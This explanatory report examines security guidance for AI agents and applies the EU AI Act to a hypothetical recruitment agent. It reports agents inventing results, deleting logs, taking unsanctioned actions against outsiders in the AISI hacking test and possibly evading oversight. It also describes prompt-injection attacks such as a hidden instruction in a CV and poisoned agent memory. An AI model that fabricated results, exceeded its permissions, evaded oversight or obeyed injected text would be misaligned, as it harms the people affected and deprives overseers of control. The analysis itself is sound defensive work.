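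*Structural* risks arise from the connections between agents and tools. In the agencies' example, a small coordination fault leads agents to keep passing an unclear task to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent results, which others accept as true. Testing each agent separately might miss the problem, because it lies in how they interact.

*Accountability* risks concern the difficulty of tracing a mistake to its cause. If one agent plans a payment, another retrieves the details and a third makes the payment, each has information about only part of the job, and their logs may be in different places. An investigator may then be unable to tell which agent or design decision caused the error.

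The groups overlap. Deleting the firewall logs, for example, was a failure of behaviour, but narrower permissions would have prevented it. The list is probably more useful to an organisation for finding problems it has overlooked than for sorting each problem under one heading.

### The procurement agent

The agencies' scenario for privilege risks also includes elements of the other risk groups. A company uses an agent to approve purchases and correspond with suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on this agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses it to gain the agent's access. The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert, and the logs attribute these actions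 to the trusted agent.

This is an example of the confused deputy problem. The financial system confirms that the agent is allowed to approve payments, but nothing checks whether the request came from someone entitled to make it.

The guidance contains a control for every link in this chain, though it lists them by stage of development, not by scenario. Matched to the scenario, they look like this:

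| What goes wrong | Control that breaks the link |
|---|---|
| The agent has broad access, checked once | Minimum permissions, temporary credentials for sensitive actions, and a new check on each request |
| Other agents trust its output | Confirmation of critical details from several sources, and strict limits on what one agent can hand to another |
| An attacker compromises a minor tool | A list of approved tools and versions, with regular security checks |
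| The tool gains the agent's full access | Separate agents for reading, coordinating and acting, and verification of who is making each request |
| The attacker changes contracts and approves payments | Human approval before any high-impact action |
| The logs look legitimate | Logs that the agent cannot alter, and independent monitoring that compares them with the agent's own reports |

Of these controls, narrow permissions are more dependable than a list of approved tools or identity checks because they don't require anyone to notice the attack. If a tool only supplies delivery dates, nothing that comes from it should be able to trigger a payment. A list of approved tools keeps out unknown ones, but the attacker in the scenario compromised a tool that the company already used. Checking the tool's identity doesn't help much either, since only the person controlling it has changed.

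Human approval is only as reliable as the information the approver can see. Suppose an employee is asked to approve a €9,000 payment to a regular supplier under an existing contract. If an attacker has already changed the amount and bank account in that contract, the request will match it. To detect the change, the employee would need to check a record that the agent can't edit or telephone the supplier.

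Better logs don't stop the first payment, but they may help someone notice it sooner. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that detection software looks for departures from normal behaviour and may miss an attacker using a genuine agent's identity. For example, a procurement agent approves payments every day, so another approval would not look unusual to the software.

### The advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks

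The agencies' recommended limit on agent use does not match how organisations use agents now. The guidance opens by acknowledging that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support mission-critical work, but three paragraphs later it advises using them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The Canadian edition, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), still contained both statements after its latest modification on 10 September.

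Agents in several of Singapore's case studies would exceed the ceiling. Terminal 3's agent pays salaries. At Bank of Singapore, an OCBC subsidiary, agents read clients' tax submissions and property documents and draft memos on where their wealth came from. These documents are about as sensitive as any data a bank holds, but the agents can't start work on their own or approve a client, and employees check both the extracted figures and the finished memo. The ceiling would exclude these agents as well as one that could move clients' money. IMDA would distinguish between the two cases because it counts access to sensitive data and the power to act as separate factors.

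The ceiling is also hard to reconcile with the agencies' other recommendations. They advise deploying agents in phases with "progressively increasing access and autonomy", and requiring human approval for high-stakes actions. A company that permanently limited its agents to low-risk tasks would have little use for either. The guidance's conclusion recommends *beginning* with low-risk tasks and being cautious until security practices and standards mature, which suggests the ceiling is a starting point. That reading is more workable, though "should only use" is an odd way to express it. It also fits better with a September 2026 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, one of the six agencies. *One does not simply defend agentically* encouraged defenders to explore "agentic cyber defence", even though defending a network is rarely a low-risk task.

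The agencies recommend continuous evaluation to decide when to expand an agent's scope and when to reduce it after failures. They don't specify what evidence would justify moving to the next phase, and leave the organisation to set that standard.

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, has introduced coding agents in phases, with each extension depending on controls it had already built and tested. In October 2025 it gave the agents to its own developers, for use only on non-critical systems with less sensitive data. The agents could not connect to outside tool servers. During this phase GovTech built central logging and a controlled route to approved servers, then had testers attack the safeguards. In mid-2026 it was starting to extend the agents to developers in other government agencies, with contractors to follow. Neither the GovTech case study nor the six agencies' guidance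 gives an error rate that would stop a rollout or send it back a phase.

The shop could choose such a rate. It might first have the agent draft refunds for an employee to issue, then compare the drafts with what the employee issued. If the employee found no errors in 300 drafts, the shop could be 95% confident that the true error rate was below about 1%. It might then let the agent issue refunds of up to €50 on its own, and withdraw that permission if the error rate rose above 1%. The trial would reveal little about attackers, who may not send anything until the agent can pay.

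### What the UK advised in August 2026

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued further advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models acted without authorisation. Formal guidance will replace this interim advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. UK Defence Journal reported that the NCSC had already warned on 4 August about incidents during tests on the open internet.

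On 28 July that year, the security team at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers leaving the institute's research systems during a test of agents' hacking abilities. AISI found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, across 10 of 122 runs. The actions included attempts to insert malicious code into an open software project, according to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026). The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

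Ten runs in 122 is about 8%, but that rate comes from a single hacking challenge and can't be applied to agents that do office work. The incident is more informative about oversight. Staff noticed it because they were monitoring network traffic, which limited the harm, but by then the agents had already acted against outsiders. A network that blocked the connections would have prevented the harm.

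Much of the August advice is about such barriers. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports that the NCSC recommends always running agents in a sandbox, an environment that controls which systems they can reach. The NCSC advises blocking network connections by default and allowing only those the task requires. It defines four levels of network restriction, from unrestricted access to no outside connection, with the model running locally. Because an agent may find weaknesses in its sandbox, the NCSC recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks on them.

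The advice is that an agent's instructions should state its goal, what it may do and when to stop and ask. During a long task, the software may lose an important restriction when it condenses earlier material to save space, so the organisation may need to repeat it. The NCSC also advises organisations to "not rely on prompting alone", and OpenAI's workplace tests support this advice.

The NCSC also suggests introducing agents in stages. An organisation can run them only during office hours at first, when people are available to watch, and let them run on nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective. That would suit the shop, because its daily cap works only if somebody is watching.

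Finally, an organisation should be able to stop an agent immediately, although this won't recover money the agent has already paid. Ending the agent's own program may not be enough, so the NCSC recommends being able to cut its network access and its connection to the model as well. A shop that bought its agent from a software firm should find out in advance whether it can do this itself at any hour or has to wait for the firm.

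### Who approves what

All three sets of advice tie approval to the consequences of an action, but they assign decisions to different people. Under IMDA's framework, senior managers define what the organisation may use agents for and which data the agents may access. Product teams design the controls, and users review the agent's work and may set stricter limits for themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that system designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs approval. Turner reports that the NCSC wants named individuals or groups to be responsible for what an agent does.

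The six agencies suggest requiring several agents to approve actions with moderate stakes, and also requiring a person's approval when the stakes are high. This saves people's time, but extra agents give less protection than extra people would. If the agents all run on the same model, a planted instruction that fools one may fool the others. A shop that wants a second check on refunds might do better with a simple program that compares each refund with the order.

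The NCSC distinguishes between agents whose every action a person approves in advance, agents that a person watches and can stop, and agents that run without review. It recommends keeping human oversight alongside technical controls for higher-risk uses. IMDA describes similar levels, including one in which the agent needs approval only at critical points, such as a payment above a set amount. Its framework also lists payments in general among the irreversible actions that may need approval, which could conflict with the use of a threshold. A threshold is the better reading for the shop, because approving every €45 refund would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

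The six agencies and IMDA both tell organisations to consider impact, likelihood and whether an action is reversible when judging risk. But IMDA lets an organisation accept any residual risk it finds tolerable, while the agencies' ceiling rules out some uses however good the controls are. The NCSC's August advice is closer to IMDA's approach, as it starts from how much autonomy the organisation needs and how much risk it will accept.

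The weakness of that flexibility is that the organisation judges its own risk, but others may bear the harm. The shop might tolerate an agent that sends one email in 10,000 to the wrong customer, but the person whose address it disclosed would not. Neither document gives that person a say, which is one reason binding law, such as the risk management rules of the EU's AI Act, may require more of a company than voluntary guidance recommends.

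### When people approve by habit

Human approval protects an organisation only if the approver is paying attention, and a more reliable agent can make approvers less attentive. Someone who has approved 500 correct refunds is likely to approve the next one without reading it. IMDA calls this automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially when it has been reliable.

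Human approval also becomes harder to staff as the number of agents grows. If a company has 1,000 agents that each request ten approvals a day, and each approval takes a person 30 seconds, the reviews take about 83 hours a day, which is more than ten full-time employees can do. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) predicts that companies will soon run thousands of agents and reports that experts do not always recommend human approval.

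The six agencies recommend reserving human approval for actions where an error would be serious, such as deleting critical records, and combining it with other controls. They also recommend testing whether agents can get around human review. Such tests would detect an agent that avoids asking for approval, but not a reviewer who approves every request.

IMDA advises keeping approval requests short, making the risk clear, and requiring approvers to give a written reason for high-risk decisions. Tencent's coding agent, for example, explains complicated commands in plain language before asking a developer to approve them. It also remembers some approvals, which reduces the number of requests but lets one careless approval cover many later actions. To limit this risk, the agent asks again if a later command looks suspicious.

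IMDA also recommends measuring how often reviewers reject or change the agent's actions and how long reviews take. A very low rejection rate may mean that reviewers are approving by habit or that the agent is good. If the agent makes an error in one in 100 of the shop's 1,000 monthly refund requests, an attentive employee should reject about ten, so a month without rejections is a clear warning. If the agent improves to one error in 1,000, even a perfect reviewer would have nothing to reject in about 37% of months. The rejection rate therefore becomes less informative as the agent improves, which is also when reviewers are most likely to start approving by habit.

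The shop could test its reviewer more directly by inserting a few refund requests it knows are wrong, with payments disabled. If the employee approves them, the shop learns that bad requests are getting through, which the rejection rate might not show for months.

Neither document offers data on how often people approve harmful actions by habit, or on whether the recommended remedies work. The case studies contain only indirect evidence. GovTech found the burden on approvers serious enough that it let developers run some commands in a sandbox without asking each time. Reducing the number of decisions this way seems more promising than urging people to concentrate harder.

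For the shop, that could mean requiring approval only for refunds above €200. An employee might then see 20 requests a month instead of 1,000, and could spend several minutes on each. The shop would still need its daily cap to limit theft through smaller refunds.

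## Risk management for a recruitment agent under the EU AI Act

Companies have less freedom to decide how much risk is tolerable in high-risk systems under the EU AI Act than under voluntary guidance. Recruitment is one of the clearest cases.

Suppose a software firm sells an agent that handles job applications, and a hotel chain uses it for 10,000 CVs a year. The agent reads each CV, ranks the candidates for each job, books interviews with about 1,000 people and sends rejections to the other 9,000. The firm built the agent on a language model that it buys from a large AI developer. The Act's high-risk duties don't start until 2 December 2027, but the firm has to design for them now if it wants to keep selling the agent after that date.

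### Why recruitment makes the agent high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and point 4 covers recruitment, including software that filters applications or evaluates candidates. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, explains how the Commission reads the list. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The hotel chain's agent scores, ranks and shortlists candidates. The guidelines' examples of high-risk systems include tools that do any of these, according to *Draft Guidelines on High-Risk AI Classification*, a summary by the law firm McCann FitzGerald.

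Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence decisions. The provider must show that the system meets at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgement.
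- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

The software firm would have a weak case for calling the ranking preparatory. A hotel manager interviews the candidates and decides whom to hire, but 9,000 people never get an interview. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that, under the draft guidelines, a system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation is not preparatory. The European Commission also reasons that human involvement cannot change what a system is for, so having a recruiter approve every rejection wouldn't take the system out of the high-risk category.

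A system whose use is on the list is always high-risk if it profiles people, so the exemption does not apply. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their performance at work. Ranking candidates by suitability fits that definition.

The firm could sell interview booking as a separate product for candidates whom a recruiter has already chosen. That would probably qualify as a narrow procedural task. Splitting the existing agent into separate sub-agents for reading CVs, scoring them and sending emails would not avoid high-risk classification, because the draft treats linked agents that together serve a high-risk purpose as a single system.

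The draft also affects companies that sell general office agents. If a provider presents its agent as suitable for almost any task and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the agent's intended purpose. An exclusion in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising showed the agent sorting CVs. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this a very significant expansion of the high-risk rules. The Commission's reading is still reasonable, since a company could otherwise sell its agent to recruiters while disclaiming the duties that apply to high-risk uses.

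### Identifying the risks

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the system's life. For the recruitment agent, the main concern is discrimination. The software firm starts with the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of using the agent as intended. For example, the agent could misread a foreign qualification or give lower scores to people with career breaks, which would disadvantage more women than men. A candidate could hide instructions in a CV telling the agent to rank that CV first.

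The firm must then consider *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, meaning use outside the intended purpose that it could expect from ordinary human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. A manager might use the agent's scores to choose staff for redundancy, or the chain might connect the agent to a payroll tool that sets starting salaries according to rank. Neither misuse has to be malicious, and the firm can't dismiss either just because its manual forbids it.

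The firm must first eliminate or reduce each risk through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks it can't eliminate, and give the employer information and, where appropriate, training. The firm therefore can't just put a warning about career breaks in the manual instead of fixing the ranking.

The firm might record its analysis in a risk register like this one, with invented limits:

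| Risk | Main measure | Limit set before testing |
|---|---|---|
| Lower scores for career breaks | Remove employment gaps from the data used for ranking | Invitation rates for otherwise identical CVs, with and without a break, differ by at most 1 percentage point |
| Rejection of strong candidates | Hold rejections for two working days while a recruiter checks borderline cases | The agent rejects at most 2% of candidates whom experienced recruiters would interview |
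| Hidden instructions in a CV | Use a separate model without tools to extract facts from the CV | At most 1% of adaptive attacks get a weak candidate shortlisted |
| Use of scores for redundancies | Block access to staff records and delete scores after hiring | No test succeeds in scoring a current employee |

None of these measures fully removes the risk it addresses. For example, a CV with the employment gaps removed still shows total years of experience, which partly reveals the gaps. The third risk also falls under the Act's separate cybersecurity requirements in Article 15.

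### Setting and testing the limits

The provider must judge that the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk are acceptable, but Article 9 gives no figures. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a risk management standard, prEN 18228, to help providers comply. The draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels. It also doesn't cover risks to organisations themselves, so the firm can't justify the 2% limit by arguing that its customer would lose little money. It has to consider the risk to rejected candidates, although the Act doesn't require it to consult them.

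Suppose 1,000 of the hotel chain's applicants each year deserve an interview. An error rate of 2% means that 20 of them are rejected by mistake. Whether that is acceptable depends partly on the firm's alternatives. A 2% rate is hard to defend if a cheap check would halve it.

Article 9 also requires the firm to test the agent before sale against metrics and thresholds that it has already defined. Otherwise, a firm that measured an error rate of 3% could decide afterwards that 3% was fine. For the second entry in the register, the firm might collect 500 CVs from candidates whom a panel of recruiters would interview, and mix them with typical applications. If it wants 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 2%, the agent can wrongly reject at most four of the 500. An agent with a true error rate of exactly 2% would make four or fewer mistakes only about 3% of the time. It would make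 five or fewer about 7% of the time, which is more than the 5% that 95% confidence allows.

The agent can pass this test and still treat groups unequally. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 strong candidates trained abroad, and the agent mistakenly rejects 20 strong candidates, 12 of them from this group. The overall error rate is still 2%, but it is 12% for those who trained abroad and 0.9% for everyone else. A test set of 500 would include only about 50 people who trained abroad, too few for a precise estimate, so the firm needs a larger sample of them.

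After selling the agent, the firm must collect information about how it performs and revise the risk analysis. If recruiters at several hotels report that the agent misreads apprenticeship certificates, the firm should add the problem to the register and test a fix.

### Dividing the duties among three companies

The software firm is the provider of the high-risk system, so it has most of the duties. It must manage risk, design the agent so that people can oversee it, and carry out a *conformity assessment*, a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For recruitment systems, the provider does this check itself, with no outside inspector.

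The model developer has separate duties for the model. Nannini and colleagues explain that the agent's provider must obtain the developer's technical documentation and account for the model's known limitations in its own risk management. Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers, covering the information and technical help the provider needs. The software firm should use this agreement to require notice of model updates, because it can't retest the agent for a change it doesn't know about.

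The hotel chain is the deployer. Under Article 26, it must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must monitor the agent, and if it has reason to think the agent presents a risk, it must stop using it and alert the provider. It must also retain the logs it controls and tell candidates that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the agent's purpose.

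An employer can take on the provider's duties without writing any software. The European Commission lists three ways in which this can happen under Article 25:

- The employer puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract can allocate the duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that the system becomes high-risk.

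Under the third route, the online shop from the earlier examples would become the provider of a high-risk recruitment system if it told its refund agent to rank applicants for a warehouse job. It would then need everything the software firm has to prepare, including a risk management process and a conformity assessment. The refund agent's original provider would have to cooperate, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its agent into a high-risk system.

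If the hotel chain used the recruitment agent to select staff for redundancy, the third route would not apply, because the agent is already high-risk. The second route probably would, because the definition of a substantial modification includes a change to the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Entering new job criteria through the settings described in the manual would not make the chain a provider. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on these boundaries.

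### Oversight of an agent that works faster than people

When a job advert closes, the hotel chain might have 400 applications. The agent could rank them and send 360 rejections in minutes. A recruiter who spends three minutes on each CV would need 20 hours to read them all.

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, to a degree that suits its risks, autonomy and context. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its limitations, override its output and stop it. The Act doesn't require a person to approve every action. Nannini and colleagues argue that checking afterwards is insufficient when an action is irreversible and leaves an unacceptable residual risk. A rejection is nearly irreversible because, although the chain can send a correction, it may have filled the job by then.

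The recruiter doesn't have to keep up with the agent if the software delays actions with serious consequences. The agent could rank all 400 candidates at once, while the email system holds the rejections for two working days. In that time, the recruiter could read the 40 CVs closest to the cut-off and a random 20 of the other rejected ones, which would take three hours. Nannini and colleagues recommend pausing only the steps that depend on the action under review. Interviews with the strongest candidates could therefore go ahead.

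The random sample is likely to catch few mistakes. Over 25 such adverts, the recruiter would read 500 randomly chosen rejections. If 20 of the 9,000 rejections each year are mistakes, the sample would contain about one. Reading borderline cases is probably a better use of the time, because mistakes are more likely there, but the recruiter would miss a strong candidate whom the agent had ranked near the bottom. To detect such errors, the chain needs separate tests with CVs whose quality it already knows.

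The email system should enforce the delay, so that the agent can't shorten it. Nannini and colleagues warn that a model may have learned to evade oversight, either from its training data or because training rewarded it for doing so.

The recruiter also needs the time and authority to disagree with the agent. The paper cites the legal scholar Fink's concern that a human overseer can become a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented. A recruiter with ten minutes to approve 360 rejections would be in that position. Data protection law is another reason for real review, because it restricts significant decisions that software makes on its own.

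### When the agent's behaviour changes

A conformity assessment describes the agent as the software firm tested it, but the agent the chain uses a year later may behave differently. The model developer may have updated the model, the firm may have added a tool, or the agent may have stored notes that influence its later rankings.

Under Article 3(23), a change after sale is a *substantial modification* if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the assessed purpose. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. Applied to the recruitment agent, the definition gives results like these:

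| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The firm updates the model under a plan in its original assessment, and the agent passes every test again | Not a substantial modification |
| The model developer replaces the model without notice, and mistaken rejections exceed the 2% limit | Probably a substantial modification |
| The firm adds an unplanned tool that searches candidates' social media | Probably a substantial modification, since nobody assessed the effect of the new data on discrimination or privacy |
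| Stored notes gradually change the ranking | Unclear |

Nannini and colleagues distinguish three kinds of behavioural change. Choosing between documented tools or looking up a job description is expected adaptation, and doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it. Continued training that alters the model may count as one if the assessment didn't cover it. The hardest is *emergent drift*, in which behaviour moves away from what the provider assessed without anyone deciding to change it.

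Stored notes can cause emergent drift. Suppose the agent saves a note about a recruiter's apparent preference each time the recruiter overrides its ranking. Recruiters often favour people from large hotel chains. After a few hundred notes, candidates from family-run hotels get interviews 6% of the time, down from 10%, although their CVs are no weaker. The firm planned for the agent to keep notes but didn't foresee this effect. No single note changed much, so the modification has no obvious date.

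EU product law is a poor fit for a recruitment agent that changes continuously. The paper points out that the Commission's general guide to product rules was written with separate software updates in mind, and it calls this mismatch the deepest structural tension in the current framework. A firm can reduce the problem by deciding in advance how far the agent's behaviour may change. For example, it can set a limit on the difference in interview rates between comparable candidates, then stop and reassess the agent if that limit is breached.

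### Whether a drifting agent can comply

Nannini and colleagues concluded in April 2026 that providers cannot currently place high-risk agents with untraceable drift on the EU market. They argue that a conformity assessment covers a certain range of behaviour, and if the provider can't tell whether the agent is still within that range, it can't show that the agent remains accurate and robust or that people can oversee it effectively. The provider also can't do the monitoring that the Act requires after sale. The agent therefore fails several requirements, even if it has not harmed anyone.

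They were wrong to describe this as the current legal position, because the high-risk requirements did not apply to recruitment agents in April 2026 and still don't. Their argument is better read as a prediction about what will happen when the requirements start to apply.

The prediction is persuasive for agents whose drift is untraceable, but providers can avoid much of that drift. The software firm could fix the model version, allow only documented tools and delete the agent's notes after each job. The agent would lose some of its ability to adapt to each hotel, but a recruitment agent hardly needs an open-ended memory. If the firm keeps the notes, the paper recommends saving versions of the agent's memory, tools and rules at set intervals, comparing its behaviour with the original assessment, and reassessing it when the difference exceeds a defined threshold.

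Such monitoring can work even though an agent's results vary by chance. Suppose the firm tests a copy of the agent, with its current notes, on 500 new CVs from strong candidates every month. At the original error rate of 0.8%, it would expect four mistaken rejections, and an alarm set at nine or more would go off by chance in about 2% of months. If the error rate doubled to 1.6%, the alarm would catch it in about 40% of months and have a nearly 80% chance of doing so within three months. If the rate rose to 4%, the alarm would almost certainly go off in the first month. Smaller increases are therefore more likely to escape detection, but they also harm fewer people on average.

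The average could still hide a large change for a small group, such as candidates from family-run hotels. Real applications may also differ from the test CVs. Nannini and colleagues add that methods for evaluating agents are still immature, particularly for several agents working together. A provider may therefore do everything reasonable and still have no recognised way to prove that its agent complies.

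However, the Act doesn't clearly require perfect detection. Article 9 allows some residual risk, and a provider can treat undetected drift as one of the risks it estimates and reduces. The firm has a good case if it can show that serious drift would trigger an alarm within a month, but almost none if its agent can acquire new tools and rewrite its own memory without leaving a record. The paper's conclusion is sound for agents like that, but it doesn't follow that recruitment agents in general can't comply.

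### Whether the Act's assumptions fit agents

Legislators did not draft the Act with today's agents in mind. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) accepts that the Act applies to agents in principle but argues that it falls short in practice. Nannini and colleagues are more optimistic. They think the Act's technology-neutral duties already address the risks of agents in principle, but they find serious gaps in how to apply them.

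One of Gardhouse and Oueslati's objections is that measuring accuracy requires a right answer, which many of the tasks given to agents don't have. This is partly true of recruitment, since two experienced recruiters could reasonably choose different shortlists from the same 400 CVs. The software firm could limit its tests to candidates its panel agreed on, but those are the easy cases. It can still measure whether the agent treats otherwise identical CVs differently, because that doesn't require a right shortlist.

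They also object that the Act treats stopping a system as straightforward, when an agent may already have taken actions that nobody can undo. That is a serious problem for an agent that trades shares or places orders within seconds. It is less serious for the recruitment agent, because nothing important is lost if rejection emails wait in a queue for two days, and a stop button works while they are still there. The Act's duty to design for oversight leads to this delay, which is a sensible solution, even though the duty doesn't mention agents.

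A stronger objection is that the hotel chain does not have to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment*. Certain deployers must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's rights before using it, but this requirement doesn't generally apply to private employers. The software firm must still consider discrimination under Article 9, but it knows less than the chain about who applies for jobs at each hotel. A technical standard for providers cannot impose a duty on employers that is missing from the Act.

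Gardhouse and Oueslati mostly propose to close the gaps through harmonised standards and guidance from the Commission's AI Office, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. The general duties seem adequate for a recruitment agent with fixed tools and little memory. The critics have the better case for agents with more freedom to change how they work, because the duties are harder to apply to them.

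Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Act's requirements for high-risk systems as excessive. She describes the July 2026 amendment as more cosmetic than real and thinks it mainly provided more time.

### Start dates and the unfinished standard

The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its recitals cite late technical standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The duties for the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, as set out in Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For AI in regulated products, such as safety parts of machinery, the European Commission lists the new date as 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

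The Act also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Replacing the agent's model could count as such a change and end the exemption. The European Commission's draft guidelines give the cut-off as 2 August 2026, but they predate the final amendment, so a provider relying on the exemption should check the amended Article 111.

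The risk management standard is late as well. National standards bodies began their formal review of prEN 18228 on 7 May 2026, and the catalogue entry for CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* lists a planned publication date of 30 March 2027. In Germany, the public could comment on the national edition of the draft, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), until 11 November 2026. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to let AI standards skip the final formal vote after a positive review. If a standard skips the vote, comments from the review would have to wait for its next version.

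If the standard appears on schedule, providers will have about eight months to apply it before the duties start. The presumption of compliance will begin only when the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal. The draft also incorporates parts of a second unfinished standard, on logging, transparency and human oversight. The software firm would be unwise to wait for either standard, since it can already build its register and tests from Article 9. The draft also lets providers set acceptable risk levels, so the firm will probably still have to decide for itself whether 20 mistaken rejections a year are too many.

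## Robustness and cybersecurity for the same agent under EU law

Suppose a candidate for a job at the hotel chain hides a sentence in a CV telling the recruitment agent to rank that CV first. The recruiter doesn't see it, the agent follows it, and a weak candidate gets an interview that should have gone to someone else. The software firm that sells the agent has to guard against this under Article 15 of the AI Act, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The July 2026 amendment delayed the article's application to recruitment agents until 2 December 2027 but didn't change its wording.

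### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 of *Article 15*, available in full on the European Commission's AI Act help site, requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life, but gives no figures. The consistency requirement matters for an agent built on another company's model, because a model update could weaken the resistance to hidden instructions that the agent had at launch, leaving the firm with a compliance problem even though it changed nothing itself.

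Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. It doesn't mention cybersecurity, though "any other relevant performance metrics" may include it, so firms can't count on an official test of whether an agent can be hijacked.

Under paragraph 3, the instructions for use must state the agent's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The software firm might declare that the agent mistakenly rejects 0.8% of strong candidates and explain how it measured this. Paragraph 3 doesn't cover attack success rates, but Article 13 requires the instructions to include the levels of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested.

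Paragraph 4 requires a high-risk system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. For example, software might read a two-column CV in the wrong order and attach the dates to the wrong jobs, or the calendar might time out after the agent has booked half the interviews. The provider must take technical and organisational measures, which may include backups and fail-safe plans. A sensible fail-safe for an unreadable CV is to send it to a recruiter instead of giving it a low score.

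The same paragraph covers *feedback loops* in systems that continue to learn after sale, where biased outputs influence the input for later decisions. The recruitment agent would create one if it learned from the hotel chain's records of successful employees. The chain would never hire the people the agent had ranked low, so the records could contain no evidence that the agent had been wrong about them. The Act doesn't define continued learning, so it is less clear whether the paragraph applies to an agent that saves notes while its model stays the same. The firm should assume that it does, since the notes can also create a feedback loop.

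The cybersecurity duty is in paragraph 5. A high-risk system must be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities, and the technical solutions must be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Nannini and colleagues cite paragraph 4 for this duty, possibly because the duty was in the fourth paragraph in the Commission's 2021 proposal. The difference matters because the phrase "as resilient as possible" appears only in paragraph 4.

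### Whether the article covers a hidden instruction

Paragraph 5 doesn't mention prompt injection. It lists data poisoning (manipulated training data), model poisoning (manipulated pre-trained components), adversarial examples or model evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The closest match is adversarial examples, described as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". A CV with a hidden instruction fits that description if ranking a weak candidate first counts as a mistake.

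The technical argument against this reading is that researchers often use "adversarial example" for a slightly altered input that a model misreads, such as a photograph with faint noise added. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction has read the text correctly, but acts on it as if it came from the employer. The draft European standard on AI cybersecurity, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation, and separately defines *indirect prompt injection*, the type of attack in the CV.

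The label probably makes little difference. Paragraph 5 requires measures against the listed attacks "where appropriate" and doesn't present the list as complete. The general duty in its first sentence covers the hidden instruction anyway, since the candidate is a third party who exploits a vulnerability to alter the agent's output. The candidate was authorised to submit a CV, as a lawyer for the firm might argue, but the hotel chain invited candidates to describe their experience, not to set their own ranking.

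The general duty is limited to third parties, so it would arguably not apply if one of the hotel chain's own recruiters planted an instruction to help a friend. The firm would still have to consider that possibility as foreseeable misuse under Article 9.

A hidden instruction in one job application could also affect how the agent ranks later candidates. For example, it could get the agent to save a note that candidates from a certain employment agency are always suitable, which could distort rankings for months. Article 15 describes data poisoning only as manipulation of the training data set, but the draft standard's definition extends to data that a system retrieves while in use, which would include the agent's notes.

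### What "appropriate" could mean for the CV attack

The figures in this example are invented. Of the 10,000 CVs the agent reads in a year, 20 contain a hidden instruction, and each of these attacks has an independent 2% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%, and the expected number of successes a year is 0.4. The 2% rate exceeds the 1% limit in the firm's risk register, but even at 1%, the chance of at least one success would be about 18%.

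The attacks might not be independent. If all 20 candidates had used the same CV-writing service, which added the same hidden sentence, the attack might work for all of them or for none. The chance of any success would then be only 2%, but a success would let all 20 weak candidates through, so the average number getting through would still be 0.4.

The harm from a successful attack depends on what the agent can do. Suppose each job has 400 applicants, of whom 40 deserve an interview. In the worst case, a hidden instruction gets the agent to reject all 40, and the agent emails them immediately. At a rate of 0.4 a year, such attacks would cause an average of 16 wrongful rejections a year.

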